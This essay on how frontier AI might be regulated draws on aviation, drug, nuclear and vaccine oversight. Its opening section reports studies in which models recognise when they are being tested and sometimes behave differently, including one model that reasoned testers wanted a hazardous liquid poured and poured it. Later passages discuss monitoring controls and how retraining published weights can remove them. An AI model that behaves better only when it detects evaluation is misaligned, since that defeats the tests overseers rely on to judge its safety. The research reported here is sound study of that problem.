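An aircraft behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is on board, but an AI model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from safety and ability tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best about 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

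Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks to carry out with simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Noticing the test may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous task is probably both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the testers probably wanted the liquid poured, and poured it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

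Suspicion alone that a model behaves differently when tested can be enough to undermine an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. Researchers in West Virginia had exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on the road, and European regulators later made road tests compulsory. The AI equivalent would be to sample what models do for real users, with privacy safeguards, and compare it with their test results. This would catch a model that behaves worse in ordinary use than in tests, but not one that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises.

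A regulator could also ask for an argument instead of a score. British nuclear operators rely less on fixed numbers than American ones do. They submit a *safety case*, which sets out the hazards and argues that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend the same for AI developers. But a safety case still needs evidence, and in 2023 Britain's AI institute thought the science was too immature for full safety cases, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026). The benchmarks have hardly become more informative since.

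### A new model every two months

METR's list of measured models gives a rough idea of how quickly developers replace their products. It added GPT-5 on 6 August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February and GPT-5.4 on 10 April. That is one OpenAI model every two months on average. The true interval between releases was probably shorter, because METR skips some releases and had not yet measured GPT-5.5 in May.

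| Review | Usual length | OpenAI models in that time, at one every two months |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | Fewer than 1 |
| University ethics board, in GAO's small sample | About 18 weeks | 2 |
| FDA decision on a drug with a new active ingredient, after the trials | 12 months, or 8 for a significant improvement | 6, or 4 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission decision on a new reactor | 18 months, under the 2025 order | 9 |
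| FAA certification of a new type of airliner | 5 to 9 years | 30 to 54 |

The table makes AI look harder to review than it is. A drug trial is slow mainly because patients have to take the drug and wait, whereas testers can run a thousand copies of a model at once. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but broken tasks, restarts and manual checks for cheating stretch the process to at least a week or two. Thirty days therefore seems enough to test for dangers that testers already know how to look for, if there are enough testers.

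Faster tests won't help with harms that develop slowly. Williams and Scurrell (2026) point out in *The Watchtower Imperative* that some people become dependent on an AI companion over months of conversation. No test before release can detect that, and by the time the evidence came in, the developer might have replaced the model two or three times.

One way to adapt comes from influenza vaccines, whose virus strains change nearly every year. The FDA licenses a manufacturer's vaccine and its production process, then approves each year's strains without requiring another trial of whether the vaccine prevents illness. An AI regulator could likewise review a developer's safety process thoroughly every year or so and test only what was new in each model. But one year's vaccine is about as risky as the last, while developers release new models because those models can do more. A company may also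 describe a large change as a small one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

A model can also become more capable without a new release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a model may solve harder problems if its operator lets it reason for longer, make many attempts or use other software. The European Union's threshold for the riskiest models counts only the computation used in training, so it would miss these gains.

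### Published weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, and can do so faster than any airline can ground a fleet. Regulators of drugs and aircraft can also tolerate some mistaken approvals because they can limit the damage later. But nobody can recall published weights, so their oversight depends entirely on the decision made before release.

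Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling models in use, such as monitoring requests or limiting what a model may do. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But Ansari assumed that whoever runs the model cooperates, and someone who retrains a published model can remove the controls built into it. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable government running the model itself.

Publishing a model's weights has benefits, including for safety. Researchers have taken a model that could tell when it was being tested and adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. They needed access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely get unless the developer publishes the weights.

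The closest precedent for an irreversible release may be the release of a living organism. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and have since spread across much of northern Australia. Governments now generally require evidence before a release. In the United States, scientists who want to release an insect to control a weed must test in quarantine which other plants it eats, and then get a federal permit.

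An AI law could make a similar distinction by setting stricter requirements for publishing a model's weights than for offering the model over the internet. It could, for example, require a developer to run the model on its own servers for six months first, so that people had time to discover any dangerous uses while the developer could still withdraw it. This would not stop a developer in another country from publishing an equally capable model.

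### One model, countless uses

The FDA approves a drug for a named condition, so it can judge whether patients with that condition do better. A general-purpose model has no single outcome to judge, and the same answer may be safe for one person and dangerous for another. A nurse who gets the wrong dose from a chatbot will probably notice, but a confused 80-year-old at home may take it. Williams and Scurrell argue that evaluators mostly test for an imagined typical adult. They propose separate tests for six stages of life, based on what makes people vulnerable at each stage, such as young children's trust in a voice that gives them instructions. Their evidence is a collection of reported incidents, which shows that such harms happen but not how common they are.

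The number of tests grows quickly with the variety of users and uses. Six age groups, 20 kinds of use and five languages make 600 combinations. To be about 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, testers need roughly 300 trials in a row without a failure, so covering every combination would take 180,000 trials. Software could simulate that many conversations, but deciding what counts as a failure in each is much harder.

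The breadth of AI's uses is a weaker objection to the leading proposals, because they don't try to cover everything. Amodei's framework tests for four catastrophic risks, and it could leave medical advice to health regulators and lending decisions to financial ones. This division of labour already exists for electricity and computers, which no single agency approves for every purpose. Dividing oversight works less well for risks that fall under more than one regulator. Behrens and Özcan give the example of a model that could help make both chemical and biological weapons, which governments have traditionally handled under separate systems.

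### Results too dangerous to publish

A company can normally publish a drug trial without helping anyone commit a crime. Publication also protects the public from the regulator's mistakes. When the FDA approved aducanumab, outside scientists could see how weak the evidence was, and Medicare could restrict payment. An AI evaluator that found a way to make a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus could not safely publish its full results. Evaluators also have to keep their test questions private, since a model might learn the answers if the questions leaked into its training data. For this reason, METR won't run its private tasks through a service that keeps a record of them.

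Scientists can review each other's work even when it is secret. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the rival laboratories that design the warheads, assess every year whether the weapons would still work. Each laboratory has a team that reviews the other's conclusions. Two AI evaluators with security clearances could similarly repeat each other's tests, then publish their verdicts and general methods. They could publish the details of a weakness once the developer had fixed it, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

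Secret review can still go wrong if both teams share the same assumptions. A foreign partner might be more likely to disagree. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work together on how to evaluate models.

### When a stop moves the work abroad

Aviation depends on countries trusting each other's regulators. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must recognise another's certificate that an aircraft is airworthy, provided the standards behind it meet an agreed minimum. The convention's 193 member states have a strong reason to cooperate, because an airline that flies abroad needs other countries to let its planes land.

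An AI model can reach users in another country without the permission a foreign aircraft needs to land there. If the United States stopped a training run, a developer elsewhere could continue its own and might attract the customers and researchers. Governments may also want a powerful model because their rivals don't have one. The Chicago Convention avoided this problem by excluding military aircraft, but civilian and military AI are harder to separate, since a model that finds flaws in software can help repair it or attack it.

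One country's decision to halt a technology can encourage others to do the same. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after China and most other countries had. Good evidence that an AI model was dangerous might similarly persuade foreign governments to halt training. The comparison is optimistic, though, because grounding an American aircraft didn't hurt China's own manufacturers, whereas halting frontier training would hurt its AI developers.

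The International Center for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* recommended that governments agree on risk thresholds internationally and then adopt them in national law, as they have in aviation and other high-risk industries. Governments could take a smaller step and recognise each other's test results, which would spare developers from repeating the same evaluation in every country. Britain's agreements in 2026 with Australia and Germany might lead to that. But neither Australia nor Germany has a leading frontier developer, and recognition by the United States and China matters most.

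### Choosing an analogy to fit the conclusion

People who already know what kind of regulator they want can usually find an industry that supports their preference. Hassabis points to finance as a model of industry-funded oversight, while Behrens and Özcan cite the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that self-regulation can fail. Amodei compared the regulator he wanted to the FAA, and Sacks compared it to the DMV. People associate the FAA with safety and the DMV with long waits, although both agencies give permission before something goes into the air or on the road.

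Anderson-Samways and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to avoid leaving the choice of comparison to advocates by scoring US federal agencies, largely on the wording of regulations. They also interviewed five experts on regulation, whose intuitions mostly matched the scores.

Some results were odd. The Coast Guard's rules on opening drawbridges ranked above more than 99% of federal regulations. The FDA scored zero for dealing with uncertainty because its regulations don't contain the phrases the researchers searched for, even though its reviewers routinely weigh uncertain trial results. The method also still depended partly on intuition, since the researchers chose what to measure partly from earlier case studies that other people had picked by intuition.

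The search was still useful because it turned up agencies that AI researchers had overlooked, such as the FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation, which licenses rocket launches. Its rules require a safety analysis and a national security review, and are meant to protect people on the ground who never agreed to the risk. With frontier AI, the public is more like these bystanders than like airline passengers.

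Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation, which they chose because these industries could harm the public, sometimes across borders, and already had well-developed ways of managing risk. They found that in all four, the government decides how much risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they stay within that limit. In AI, as of October 2024, companies set their own limits and didn't have to prove that they stayed within them. The finding is slightly dated, since some American states and the European Union now impose binding duties, but developers still largely set their own limits.

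The study examined four industries that all had mature systems, so it can show what those systems have in common but not whether the shared features made them safe. Testing that would also have required industries with the same features and bad results. The study acknowledges that no other industry resembles AI in all its important respects.

Many safety systems arrived late and after a disaster. The US government adopted its main safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. The FDA took from 1906 to 1962 to get the approval power that people now want to copy. Behrens and Özcan hope that AI can skip this stage by adopting a finished system. A legislature could copy the power to refuse approval, but aviation's design standards contain decades of lessons from particular crashes, and AI has no equivalent.

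### Less oversight, or closer oversight?

Opponents of regulation could take these differences as a reason to wait until the science improves, but others draw the opposite conclusion. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Williams and Scurrell think constantly changing risks call for continuous outside checks.

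They have the stronger argument on measurement and secrecy. The less a fixed test reveals, the stronger Wills's case for supervisors who can ask unexpected questions. If the public can't see the results, someone independent has to see them on its behalf. Waiting is also risky, because oversight may get harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out that audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations afterwards all depend on people being able to tell what a system is doing.

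The argument is weaker on rivalry, since closer supervision of American companies does nothing about models trained and published elsewhere. Discretion also has a mixed record. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had wide discretion and used it to put off a decision. The officials who restricted Anthropic's models acted quickly, but without a published standard. A supervisor who can't measure the danger will also struggle to show that a delay was justified, and developers will have reason to contest every delay.
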